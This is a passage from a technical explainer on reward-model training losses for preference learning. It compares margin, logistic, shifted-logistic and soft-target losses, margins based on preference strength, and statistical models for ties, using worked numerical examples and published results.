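Another possibility is to bound the output. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes a network that learns features from comparisons of trajectories. Its last step is a hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the step rewards had this bound, the total for a three-step clip would lie between −3 and 3, Δ could never exceed 6, and no pair could meet a margin of 10. In that work, however, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and training adjusts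 the weights too, so bounding the features doesn't fix the reward's scale by itself. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) kept every weight between −1 and 1 in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

Early stopping also limits the scale, since the scores can only grow so far in a given number of updates. Some methods also rescale the results afterwards. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, first estimate a return for each trajectory and then rescale the estimates so that their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length. Rescaling of this kind removes any effect of the margin on the overall size of the rewards, so the margin can matter only by affecting which pairs kept changing the scores during training.

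A margin of 1 may also be much stricter in one experiment than in another if their clips differ in length. A three-step clip needs an average advantage of 0.33 per step to lead by 1.0, whereas a 60-step clip needs less than 0.02.

### When labellers split 70 to 30

Suppose many people compare the same two clips and 70 per cent prefer the first. Let Δ be the first clip's score minus the second's, and assume training can set it freely. For each loss, the average is then 0.7 times the loss at Δ plus 0.3 times the loss at −Δ.

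The logistic loss is still lowest where σ(Δ) equals the share of people who chose the first clip. That share is now 70%, so the minimum is at Δ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847.

For the margin ranking loss, the average is

0.7 × max(0, m − Δ) + 0.3 × max(0, m + Δ)

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), which is about reward models for text, uses the same weighted sum for labels split between two responses. Between −m and m, both terms are active and the slope is −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, so the loss falls as Δ rises. Beyond m, the first term is zero and the slope is +0.3. The minimum is therefore at Δ = m. With m = 1, the average loss is 1.0 at Δ = 0, 0.6 at Δ = 1 and 0.9 at Δ = 2.

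With a majority of 51 per cent, the slope between −m and m would be −0.02 instead of −0.4, but the minimum would still be at m. The size of the majority affects how strongly training pushes towards m, but not where it stops. At exactly 50 per cent the loss is flat between −m and m, so it doesn't even favour equal scores. (A hinge loss can have an extra term for ties, which a later section describes.)

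It is also possible to put a margin inside the logistic loss. The result is the shifted logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Its curve is the logistic curve moved to the right by m. With m = 1, the loss for the two walking clips is 0.693 if the labeller prefers A and 2.127 if the label is reversed. In the 70 per cent case, the slope of the average loss is zero where

0.7 × σ(m − Δ) = 0.3 × σ(m + Δ)

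For m = 1, the solution is Δ ≈ 1.43. The same calculation for other majorities gives the following score differences.

| Share preferring the first clip | Logistic | Margin ranking, m = 1 | Shifted logistic, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 3.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 5.59 |

The logistic and shifted logistic losses preserve preference strength, insofar as the size of a majority reflects it. The margin ranking loss and the 0–1 loss preserve only the direction of the preference. The average 0–1 loss, for example, is 0.3 for every positive Δ.

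The shift nearly doubles the score difference for narrow majorities and adds about m for overwhelming ones. Putting these larger differences through the ordinary sigmoid therefore gives predictions that are too confident. For example, when 70 per cent of people choose the first clip, the shifted loss gives a score difference of 1.43, and σ(1.43) is 0.81. Each majority still has its own score difference, so anyone who knows m can convert the differences back into the correct percentages.

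A network trained with a hinge loss will not give every pair the same score difference, because the pairs share clips. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by a majority of the same people. With m = 1 and a penalty on large scores, training can produce scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. A scores 2 more than C only because B ranks between them. The scores would be the same if A were vastly better than B, and B only slightly better than C.

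This can change the agent's behaviour when outcomes involve chance. In Skalse and colleagues' example, the returns were 0, 6 and 10, so the middle trajectory was better than an even gamble between the other two. With hinge scores of 0, 1 and 2, the two options are equal. One remedy, covered in the next section, is to give each pair its own margin.

### When no labels conflict

If a scripted labeller's answers are always consistent, Δ keeps growing under the logistic loss, though more and more slowly. In the walking example, with the same kind of update as before, Δ takes about 30 updates to go from 1.0 to 3, about 250 to reach 5 and about 1,800 to reach 7. With the hinge loss and m = 2, Δ stops growing after two updates.

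Once every pair has met the margin, the hinge loss has zero gradient, and only weight decay or new data can change the model. In a ranking support vector machine, the solution depends only on the close or misordered pairs, so deleting every pair that leads by more than the margin would leave the weights unchanged. Under the logistic loss, every pair keeps some influence, but a pair with a lead of 7 has only about a thousandth of the influence of a misordered one.

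Stopping at the margin has the advantage that training doesn't keep inflating the scores of clips already in the right order. But without a penalty on the weights, training with the hinge loss stops at the first solution that meets the margin, and some leads may be large only because the scores are large. The logistic loss keeps increasing the leads, with the strongest effect on pairs with the smallest leads. For weighted sums of features, long training with the logistic loss is known to turn the weights towards the direction that a ranking support vector machine without slack would choose. The two losses can therefore produce similar rankings on consistent data, even though their scores differ greatly in size.

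### Comparisons on trajectory data

Few experiments compare these losses on trajectories. A useful test would train the same network on the same labels, once with a hinge loss and once with the logistic loss, and tune the penalty for each. The three studies below come close in different ways, but none does this.

The most careful is by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They compared the logistic loss with a smoothed version of the 0–1 loss, which they call Soft-TAC:

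loss = 1 − tanh(αΔ)

The number α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 1, the loss for the two walking clips is 0.24, or 1.76 if the label is reversed. The loss can never exceed 2, and its gradient is largest near Δ = 0 and shrinks in both directions. A pair that the model gets badly wrong therefore has almost no influence, whereas under the hinge or the logistic loss it has close to the maximum. In the 70 per cent case, the average loss is 1 − 0.4 × tanh(αΔ), which keeps falling as Δ grows. Soft-TAC therefore preserves only the direction of a preference, as the hinge does, but unlike the hinge it sets no target for the gap.

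Muslimani and colleagues used the same reward models and training procedure for both losses. The results below are from three standard simulated tasks with human labels.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Logistic | True or default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, return (closer to 0 is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

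Soft-TAC did better each time, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The Lunar Lander models learned from only 148 comparisons by one person. For Reacher and Hopper, the researchers converted people's numerical ratings into thousands of pairs per person. Both losses fell far short of the true reward, so the choice between them was not the main problem in these tasks.

The differences were clearer in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, the researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and used each loss to learn the reward's weight on progress along the track, keeping the rest of the reward fixed. The logistic loss gave a weight of 0.5 and Soft-TAC gave 7.0, while the game's default was 1.0. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for the logistic loss and 276.0 for the default.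 They also left far fewer laps unfinished.

Muslimani and colleagues explain that no single weight could order every pair correctly. Under the logistic loss, the pairs that remained wrong pushed the weight down as hard as the correct pairs pushed it up, so it stopped at 0.5. Soft-TAC nearly ignored the wrong pairs. This is much like the 70 per cent calculation, with the wrong pairs as the minority. Scale mattered here because the rest of the reward was fixed, so a larger weight on progress changed the balance between speed and everything else. If training could have scaled the whole reward, a factor of 14 might have made no difference. A hinge loss would also have kept pushing on the wrong pairs at full strength, so these results don't support using one.

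Wirth and colleagues tested a piecewise linear loss. It falls by 1 for each unit by which the preferred clip outscores the other, and rises by 2 for each unit by which it falls short. Unlike a hinge loss, it has no lower bound, so only the bounds on the weights stop the scores from growing. If more than two thirds of people prefer one clip, the average loss is lowest at the largest score gap the bounds allow, and if the majority is smaller, it is lowest when the scores are equal.

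Wirth and colleagues compared the straight-line loss with a method based mainly on the 0–1 loss. They had found that the 0–1 loss alone was not enough, because many weights can order all the pairs correctly and some leave only tiny gaps. They therefore added a small sigmoid term that rewards wider gaps, but never by enough to outweigh the penalty for misordering a pair. All the labels in the comparison were scripted. The straight-line loss did better on a small grid world and was about level with the better of two versions of the other method on a bicycle-balancing task. On a pendulum task it learned fastest at first, but one version of the other method later overtook it. These results provide little evidence about the losses themselves, because the program could solve the straight-line problem exactly in under 0.1 seconds, whereas the other method relied on random sampling that took 80 to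 150 seconds and gave only approximate answers.

Bewley and colleagues also used the 0–1 loss, but to build decision trees, which assign a reward by applying a series of simple tests, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain height. Their program chose each new test by how many misordered pairs it would correct. They also tried the logistic loss for this step and found it much slower and more prone to overfitting. They compared the trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 scripted comparisons per task. They measured the drop in performance relative to an agent trained on the true reward, where 0 means no drop and 1 means no better than random behaviour. The median drop on the three tasks was 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 for the trees, and 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 for the networks.

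The models differ as well as the losses, so the 0–1 loss may not have contributed to the gap. But in two of the three tasks, the trees predicted the direction of preferences more accurately than the networks, and agents trained on the trees' rewards still performed slightly worse, so ordering more pairs correctly was not enough to produce a better reward for training.

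## Should stronger preferences get larger margins?

Suppose a labeller finds clip A, where the robot strides, slightly better than clip B, where it shuffles, and vastly better than clip C, where it falls. With a single margin of 1, the hinge loss for each comparison is zero once A scores at least 1 higher than the other clip. The shifted logistic loss with one margin for all pairs also treats the two answers identically when their score differences are equal. The reward model may still learn to score C below B, but only from other comparisons.

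If the labeller also reported how strong each preference was, these two answers would be enough to suggest that B is better than C. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that strength can improve a reward model's ordering of items, as well as the distances between them. The distances matter when outcomes involve chance, as in the earlier choice between a safe trajectory and a gamble.

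### Three ways to put strength into the loss

Let m now be a separate number for each pair, larger for stronger preferences. It can enter the loss in at least three ways:

- The shifted logistic loss, −log σ(Δ − m), uses m as a margin.
- The weighted logistic loss, −m log σ(Δ), multiplies the ordinary loss by m.
- A soft target replaces the certain label "A is better" with a probability, σ(m). The loss is then −σ(m) log σ(Δ) − (1 − σ(m)) log σ(−Δ).

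The table uses m = 2, which gives a soft target of σ(2) = 0.881. A negative push brings the two totals closer together.

| Loss | Loss at Δ = 1 | Push at Δ = 1 | Push at Δ = 2 | Push at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ignoring strength | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| Shifted | 1.313 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| Weighted | 0.627 | 0.538 | 0.238 | 0.095 |
| Soft target | 0.432 | 0.150 | 0 | −0.072 |

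The shifted loss treats m as a distance on the same scale as the scores. Suppose the labeller's margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. If training can set each score freely, this is equivalent to fitting the ordinary logistic loss and then adding 2, 1 and 0 to the scores of A, B and C. The ratings are therefore added directly to the scores, so it matters whether "much better" is coded as 2 or 3. The loss also keeps pushing A and C apart after they reach their margin, and the push is still 0.5 at Δ = 2.

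The weighted loss counts a pair with m = 2 as two ordinary pairs and sets no target for Δ. Doubling every m doubles the whole loss, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

The soft target assumes that the strength of a preference can be translated into the probability that a labeller would choose the same clip, here 88 per cent. Its loss is lowest at Δ = 2, so training doesn't push the scores apart indefinitely. But labellers can all share a weak preference. If one robot walks a little faster than another, everyone may agree that it is slightly better, and a soft target of 0.6 would then predict their answers poorly.

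The three losses also treat a pair with m = 0 differently. If m is a margin, the pair gets the ordinary logistic loss. If m is a weight, the pair adds nothing to the loss. If m sets a soft target, the target probability is 0.5, which treats the pair as a tie.

When labellers disagree, the choice of loss can determine which clip ranks higher. Suppose three people find A slightly better than B (m = 1) and two find B much better than A (m = 3). The ordinary logistic loss puts A ahead by 0.41, and the shifted loss by 0.40. With the weighted loss, the three slight preferences count for 3 and the two strong ones for 6, so B leads by 0.69. With soft targets, B leads by 0.17.

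### Margins from annotators' ratings

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used ratings as margins to train a chatbot's reward models. Annotators chose the better of two responses and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered "unsure"). Meta collected more than a million such comparisons and trained the reward models with the shifted logistic loss. For the helpfulness model, it compared two sets of margins with no margin. The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each version ordered correctly.

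| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

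The margins improved accuracy most where the preference was strongest, by up to 1.6 percentage points, but the average gain was only about half a point. Tripling the margins slightly improved accuracy on the clearer pairs and reduced it on the closest ones. Margins also made the scores more extreme and tended to split them into a high group and a low group, especially when the margins were larger. Meta warned that this could affect later reinforcement learning, because the algorithms can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

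A year later Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling", but reports no figures. The improvements may have diminished because a larger dataset has more overlapping comparisons, from which a model can learn the distances between responses without an explicit margin.

But Meta still used preference strength to choose its training pairs. Annotators rated each preference on four levels, and Meta trained only on pairs they rated "significantly better" or "better". This amounts to the weighted loss with a weight of 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest. It also removes much of the variation in strength that a margin could have expressed, so Meta's decision to drop the margin is weak evidence about datasets that keep their weak preferences.

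More recent tests often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. Δ is the difference between two responses' scores, so a margin can go into the loss in the same way.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, added margins based on strength ratings to DPO, using HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between responses. A reward model judged the results against plain DPO on 800 prompts. The version with margins won 50.6 per cent of the time for a language model with 1 billion parameters and 54.8 per cent for one with 8 billion. The 95 per cent interval for the smaller model, 47.2 to 53.9, includes 50 per cent,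 which would mean no improvement.

Soft targets have not done better in these text experiments. In the same test, MMPO, which turns preference strength into soft targets, won 49.1 and 45.8 per cent, although Khorasani and colleagues did not tune the competing methods exhaustively. Kaufmann and colleagues based soft targets on how much four annotators agreed. This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

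### When people use the scale differently

Labellers may differ in what they mean by "significantly better" and "slightly better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. Suppose two labellers perceive the same difference between two responses, but one calls it significant (m = 3) and the other calls it slight (m = 1). At Δ = 1, the push under the shifted loss is 0.881 for the first label and 0.500 for the second. Under the weighted loss it is 0.807 and 0.269, so the labeller who calls the difference significant has three times the influence.

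Ratings still contain information about preference strength when averaged over many people. In the Llama 2 data, a model trained without a margin was right on 79 per cent of the "significantly better" pairs but only 55 per cent of the "negligibly better" ones. Annotators also agreed more often on the clearer pairs. But it is doubtful that one person's rating can be used as an exact distance.

ResponseRank avoids this step by using only the order of the ratings. It groups comparisons whose strength signals are roughly comparable, for example by annotator. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a score difference of 0 at the bottom. The loss is the negative log probability of that ranking under a model that picks comparisons one at a time, each with probability proportional to exp(Δ).

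Suppose a group contains two comparisons with score differences of 2 and 1. If the labeller felt more strongly about the first, the probability of the ranking is

e²/(e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹/(e¹ + 1) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

If the labeller felt more strongly about the second comparison, the probability would be only 0.216, and training would raise the second score difference relative to the first. Ranking zero last favours positive score differences, which keeps the preferred items ahead. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(Δ), so a pair without information about strength gets the ordinary logistic loss.

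Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of strength on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons with four annotations per pair. They trained each reward model on one annotation per pair and averaged the results over 30 runs. Models trained with the ordinary logistic loss scored 52.6 on RewardBench 2. Using ratings of "slight" or "clear", ranked separately for each annotator, raised the score to 53.2, but the gain was not significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it to 55.6. Using agreement also cut the number of pairs needed to match the ordinary loss by about 30 per cent, but measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, so it didn't save any labelling.

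The agreement measure combines ratings by counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracting opposing preferences, and dividing the total by four. Changing the value of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference. This suggests that ratings become more useful when several people rate the same pair, because their individual habits partly average out.

Response time scored much worse, at 47.2. People tend to decide faster when a preference is strong, but the MultiPref annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, and longer texts took longer to read. Within one annotator's answers, the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.08.

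### Comparing one preference with another

Chittepu and colleagues propose asking for the order directly. The labeller sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. For text, the two pairs can answer different prompts. The current score difference of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

loss = −log σ(Δ of the stronger pair − Δ of the weaker pair)

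If the stronger pair leads by 1 and the weaker pair by 2, the loss is 1.313 and the push is 0.731, as with a margin of 2. But training could now reduce the loss either by raising the stronger pair's lead or by shrinking the weaker pair's lead, eventually putting the weaker pair in the wrong order. To prevent this, the researchers apply a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the margin as a constant, so the example changes the scores only through the stronger pair.

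The margin can also become unstable, because it is the model's lead on another pair, and that lead can grow without limit. In early versions, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. Chittepu and colleagues therefore clip the margin to a range from 0 to a chosen maximum. If the model ranks the weaker pair in the wrong order, the lead is negative, so the margin is set to 0 and the stronger pair gets the ordinary logistic loss. They also calculate the margins with a copy of the model that changes more slowly.

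Because of the stop-gradient, a preference only affects training when it is the stronger of two. If the program pairs preferences at random, one that is stronger than 90 per cent of the others will affect training in about 90 per cent of its pairings, and the weakest will rarely affect it. Random sampling therefore gives strong preferences more influence even before the margin has any effect. The alternative, called iterative sampling, matches each preference with the same number of weaker ones, so all preferences are used equally often.

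The researchers tested both versions with DPO on a 3-billion-parameter language model. The strength labels came from other language models' scores for the responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, so no person compared any preferences. The researchers trained six models for each method and used a larger reward model to measure how often each method's responses beat those of plain DPO.

| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | Wins against plain DPO |
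|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling improved accuracy by about 8 points over the best alternative, but random sampling produced better responses. Iterative sampling gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a model can overfit to weak preferences, which are noisy, and then write worse responses. The two simpler uses of the scores, weighting and margins, gave nearly the same accuracy, but margins won 61.3 per cent of the time and weighting 53.7. Choosing a loss by its accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore lead to a worse policy.

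The 8-point gain may have little to do with preference strength. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with random ones, accuracy under iterative sampling rose slightly. They conclude that the gain may come mainly from how often this method uses weak preferences. However, win rates fell with random labels, so the strength information does seem to have improved the responses.

Kaufmann and colleagues found something similar with random rankings of strength, which raised accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs from 70.9 to 72.2 per cent but lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 52.6 to 47.7. Training with the ordinary loss for two passes through the data instead of three raised MultiPref accuracy more, to 74.2 per cent. A method that uses strength can therefore appear to help only because it reduces overfitting.

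In a more realistic test, Chittepu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 compare preferences from a sample of 5,000. Its answers matched the order of the UltraFeedback scores 75.4 per cent of the time. They used only random sampling, since finding weaker partners for every preference takes more labelling. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent, compared with 62.8 for plain DPO and 64.0 for the weighted loss. A gain on the original RewardBench seen with the UltraFeedback labels disappeared. The trained model's responses still beat those of plain DPO 62.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.9 per cent for margins based on the scores.

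It is unknown whether people would do as well. Comparing two preferences means keeping four responses or clips in mind, which people may find harder than giving a rating.

### Difficult pairs and uncertain prompts

A margin can instead reflect how hard two responses are to tell apart. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives larger margins to harder pairs, so two responses that differ only slightly would get a large margin, whereas Llama 2 would give them a small one.

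For every batch of training data, the program calculates a cost between each preferred response and each rejected one. The cost is a weighted average of the similarity of the responses' meanings and 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The second term is large when the model doesn't yet favour the preferred response. With equal weights, two responses with a similarity of 0.9 and equal scores have a cost of 0.70. If the similarity is 0.2 and the preferred response scores 3 higher, the cost is 0.12.

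The program then uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of items at the lowest total cost and can match one item partly to each of several others. The costs of a preferred response's matches, weighted by match size, determine its margin in the shifted logistic loss. A pair's margin therefore also depends on the other pairs in the batch.

Li and colleagues report that *APLOT* is more accurate than several other reward models and trains faster, and that language models trained with its rewards match human preferences better. The approach needs no ratings, but it risks putting the most pressure on unreliable labels. Pairs are often hard to tell apart because the difference is small, and the labels for such pairs are less reliable. In the Llama 2 data, even the best version of the reward model was right on only 55 per cent of the closest pairs. *Towards Understanding the Influence of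 Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also takes margins from the model itself, using the reward model's confidence as a cheaper alternative to human annotation.

Khorasani and colleagues keep the strength ratings but adjust for uncertainty. People probably disagree more about poems than about arithmetic, so a given score difference Δ should be less decisive when the prompt asks for a poem. They give each prompt a scale q, which is larger when preferences are noisier, and put either Δ/q − m or (Δ − m)/q into the sigmoid, where m is the margin. Suppose Δ = 1, m = 2 and q increases from 1 to 2. In the first version, the score difference needed to meet the margin rises from 2 to 4. In the second, it stays at 2, but the size of the loss gradient with respect to Δ falls from 0.731 to 0.311, so an uncertain prompt has less influence on training.

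Finding q is difficult. In the second version, Δ = 1 with q = 1 gives −1, and so does Δ = 0 with q = 2. A single comparison can't distinguish between these, and most prompts in their data had only one pair of responses. They therefore trained a small network to predict q from the prompt, based on the errors of five auxiliary models on prompts those models had not seen. They note that the result may reflect the auxiliary models' own mistakes as well as uncertainty among labellers.

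For the model with 8 billion parameters, adding q to the second version raised the win rate against plain DPO only from 54.8 to 55.8 per cent. Also dividing each response's score by its length raised it to 65.3 per cent, but with this length adjustment and a constant q, it was 56.6 per cent. The larger gain thus seems to depend on combining the length adjustment with a varying q. But each method was trained only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

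### Results on trajectories

The experiments with Llama 2, preference comparisons, optimal transport and uncertainty scales all used text. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested ResponseRank on three simulated robots and a driving task in which a car merges onto a highway. A scripted labeller compared 5,000 pairs of segments, each up to 50 steps long, by their true return. The difference in return served as the strength of each preference, and the program ranked the comparisons in random groups of 16. The table shows means over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the agents' final returns.

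| Task | Accuracy, logistic | Accuracy, ResponseRank | Agent's return, logistic | Agent's return, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99.5% | 99.8% | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer | 94.8% | 97.9% | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| Walker2d | 99.6% | 100.0% | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Highway merging | 84.5% | 84.3% | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

ResponseRank had the higher average return in three of the four tasks, but all the intervals overlap. When the researchers added noise to the rewards behind the labels, it stayed ahead in the driving task at every noise level but fell behind on Walker2d at the two highest. The strength signal came from the exact difference in return, so it was better than any person could provide. These results are encouraging at most, and they don't test the method on human ratings.

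Response time might work better for clips than it did for text. Clips can all be the same length, which removes the effect of reading time, and labellers in the study by Christiano and colleagues only had to choose an answer, which took a few seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying response times on datasets with simpler labelling.

Trajectories also raise a problem that the text experiments can't reveal, because a strong preference often comes from a single event. Suppose the robot in clip C takes two good steps and falls on the third. If A leads C by 1.0, one update like those used earlier lowers each of C's three step rewards by 0.027 with the ordinary logistic loss and by 0.073 with a margin of 2. The larger margin rightly lowers the reward for the fall by more, but it also wrongly does the same to the rewards for the two good steps.

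## What should be done with ties?

A margin pushes the two clips' scores apart, which only makes sense if one clip is better. Labellers often can't say which is better. Some researchers then discard the pair, some make the labeller choose anyway, and some add a tie to the preference model as a possible answer. The right choice depends partly on what the labeller meant by a tie.

### Equal, too alike or impossible to compare

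Suppose one clip shows a robot that walks fast but wobbles, and another shows a robot that walks slowly and steadily. A labeller may see the difference clearly and judge the clips equally good because the speed exactly makes up for the wobble. Two robots that walk at 1.00 and 1.02 metres per second are too alike for a labeller to see which is faster. If one robot has walked off the screen, or the labeller has no idea how much wobble a little speed is worth, the labeller can't compare the clips at all.

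Slightly improving one clip helps distinguish these kinds of tie. Suppose the fast robot becomes slightly but visibly faster. If the clips were equally good before, it now wins. If the labeller didn't know how to weigh speed against wobble, they probably still don't. With the two nearly identical robots, the labeller may not notice a small improvement, but will prefer the improved clip if the change is large enough.

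Equally good clips should have a score difference Δ of 0. Clips that are too alike to tell apart should have a Δ near 0, but not necessarily equal to it. If the labeller can't compare the clips, the answer provides no evidence about Δ.

Whether a tie means "equal" or "too alike to tell apart" matters when ties form a chain. Suppose a robot walking at 1.00 metres per second ties with one at 1.02, which ties with one at 1.04, and so on up to 1.50. Anyone can still see that the robot at 1.50 is better than the one at 1.00. A loss that pulls every tied pair to exactly Δ = 0 would work against that preference by giving all these robots the same score.

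Christiano and colleagues gave raters a "can't tell" option, so incomparable clips weren't recorded as ties. In the Llama 2 data, ties and incomparable responses can't be separated because they shared the lowest rating.

### Treatments with only two outcomes

The simplest way to handle a tie is to discard the pair, and this is the right choice when the labeller can't compare the clips. Developers of language models often discard close pairs too, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that this wastes judgements that were expensive to collect.

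Many text datasets have no tie option, so people must pick a winner even when they have no preference. The reward model is then trained on that choice as if it were a clear preference, though it may be nearly random.

A half-and-half label splits the answer between the two clips:

loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

For the two walking clips, with Δ = 1, the loss with a half-and-half label is the average of 0.313 and 1.313, or 0.813. The minimum is 0.693, at Δ = 0. On average, half-and-half labels affect the fit in the same way as forced choices made at random, because half of those choices would have a loss of 0.313 and the other half a loss of 1.313. The half-and-half label only removes the random variation between individual choices.

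A labeller who finds two clips too alike has only reported that the difference is small, and a loss can ask for exactly that:

loss = max(0, |Δ| − τ)

Here |Δ| is the absolute difference between the scores, and τ is a tolerance. With τ = 0.5, the walking clips have a loss of 0.5, and a pair with Δ = 0.3 has a loss of zero. This reverses the margin ranking loss, since it is zero once the scores are close enough rather than far enough apart. Using both losses also helps limit the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by 100 would help the preferred clips meet their margins but push most tied pairs outside the tolerance.

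A stricter option is to use the squared difference between the scores, Δ², as the loss. It is zero only when the scores are equal, and its gradient grows as they move apart.

### Ties as a third outcome

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one of the two trajectories wins, so it gives ties zero probability. Statisticians have extended it to allow ties in two well-known ways, and Chen and colleagues explain the reasoning behind each.

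Rao and Kupper started in 1967 from the limits of perception. Imagine that a labeller perceives the true difference Δ plus some random error. In the Bradley–Terry model, A wins whenever the perceived difference is above zero. Rao and Kupper added a threshold, log θ, with θ at least 1. A wins if the perceived difference is above the threshold, B wins if it is equally far below zero, and anything in between is a tie. This gives

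P(A wins) = 1/(1 + θ exp(−Δ))

P(B wins) = 1/(1 + θ exp(Δ))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

With θ = 2 and Δ = 1, A wins with probability 0.576, the clips tie with probability 0.269, and B wins with probability 0.155. With θ = 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson started in 1970 from a rule about choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating B are exp(Δ), and Davidson wanted this to remain true when ties are possible. The Rao–Kupper model breaks the rule: in the example, the odds are 0.576 to 0.155, or 3.71, whereas exp(1) is 2.72. Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The result is

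P(A wins) = exp(Δ/2)/S

P(B wins) = exp(−Δ/2)/S

P(tie) = 2ν/S

where S = exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + 2ν makes the probabilities add up to 1, and ν sets how common ties are.

Two equally good clips tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) under the Rao–Kupper model and ν/(1 + ν) under the Davidson model. With θ = 2 and ν = ½, both probabilities are one third, so the models can be compared at the same tie rate for equally good clips.

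| Δ | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576 / 0.269 / 0.155 | 0.506 / 0.307 / 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.909 / 0.066 / 0.024 | 0.786 / 0.175 / 0.039 |

Ties die out faster under Rao–Kupper as the clips become more different. Anyone with enough tie labels could check which pattern real labellers follow.

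The models also differ in how much a tie counts. Under Rao–Kupper, the log probability of a tie is the sum of the log probabilities of the two wins, plus a constant, so a tie affects training like a full win for A and a full win for B. Under Davidson, a tie counts as half a win for each. In *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) list this as a known property of the model. They add that, as a result, if every pair of items is compared equally often, the fitted ranking is the same as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. A Bradley–Terry model with half-and-half labels would then produce the same ranking. Comparisons of clips are seldom so balanced, and even when they are, the two models can space the scores differently.

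The next table shows how strongly each treatment pulls the scores of a tied pair back together. It uses the same θ and ν as before and a tolerance of 0.5.

| Treatment of the tie | Pull at Δ = 0.25 | Pull at Δ = 1 | Pull at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half label | 0.062 | 0.231 | 0.453 |
| Davidson | 0.042 | 0.160 | 0.373 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.111 | 0.421 | 0.885 |
| Tolerance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
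| Squared difference | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |

### A margin without its ties

The Rao–Kupper probability that A wins can also be written as σ(Δ − log θ). Its negative logarithm is the shifted logistic loss from the earlier sections, with the margin m equal to log θ. A labeller who reports a win only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold has given evidence of more than a slight lead, so the loss requires a larger Δ to reach the same value than it would without the margin.

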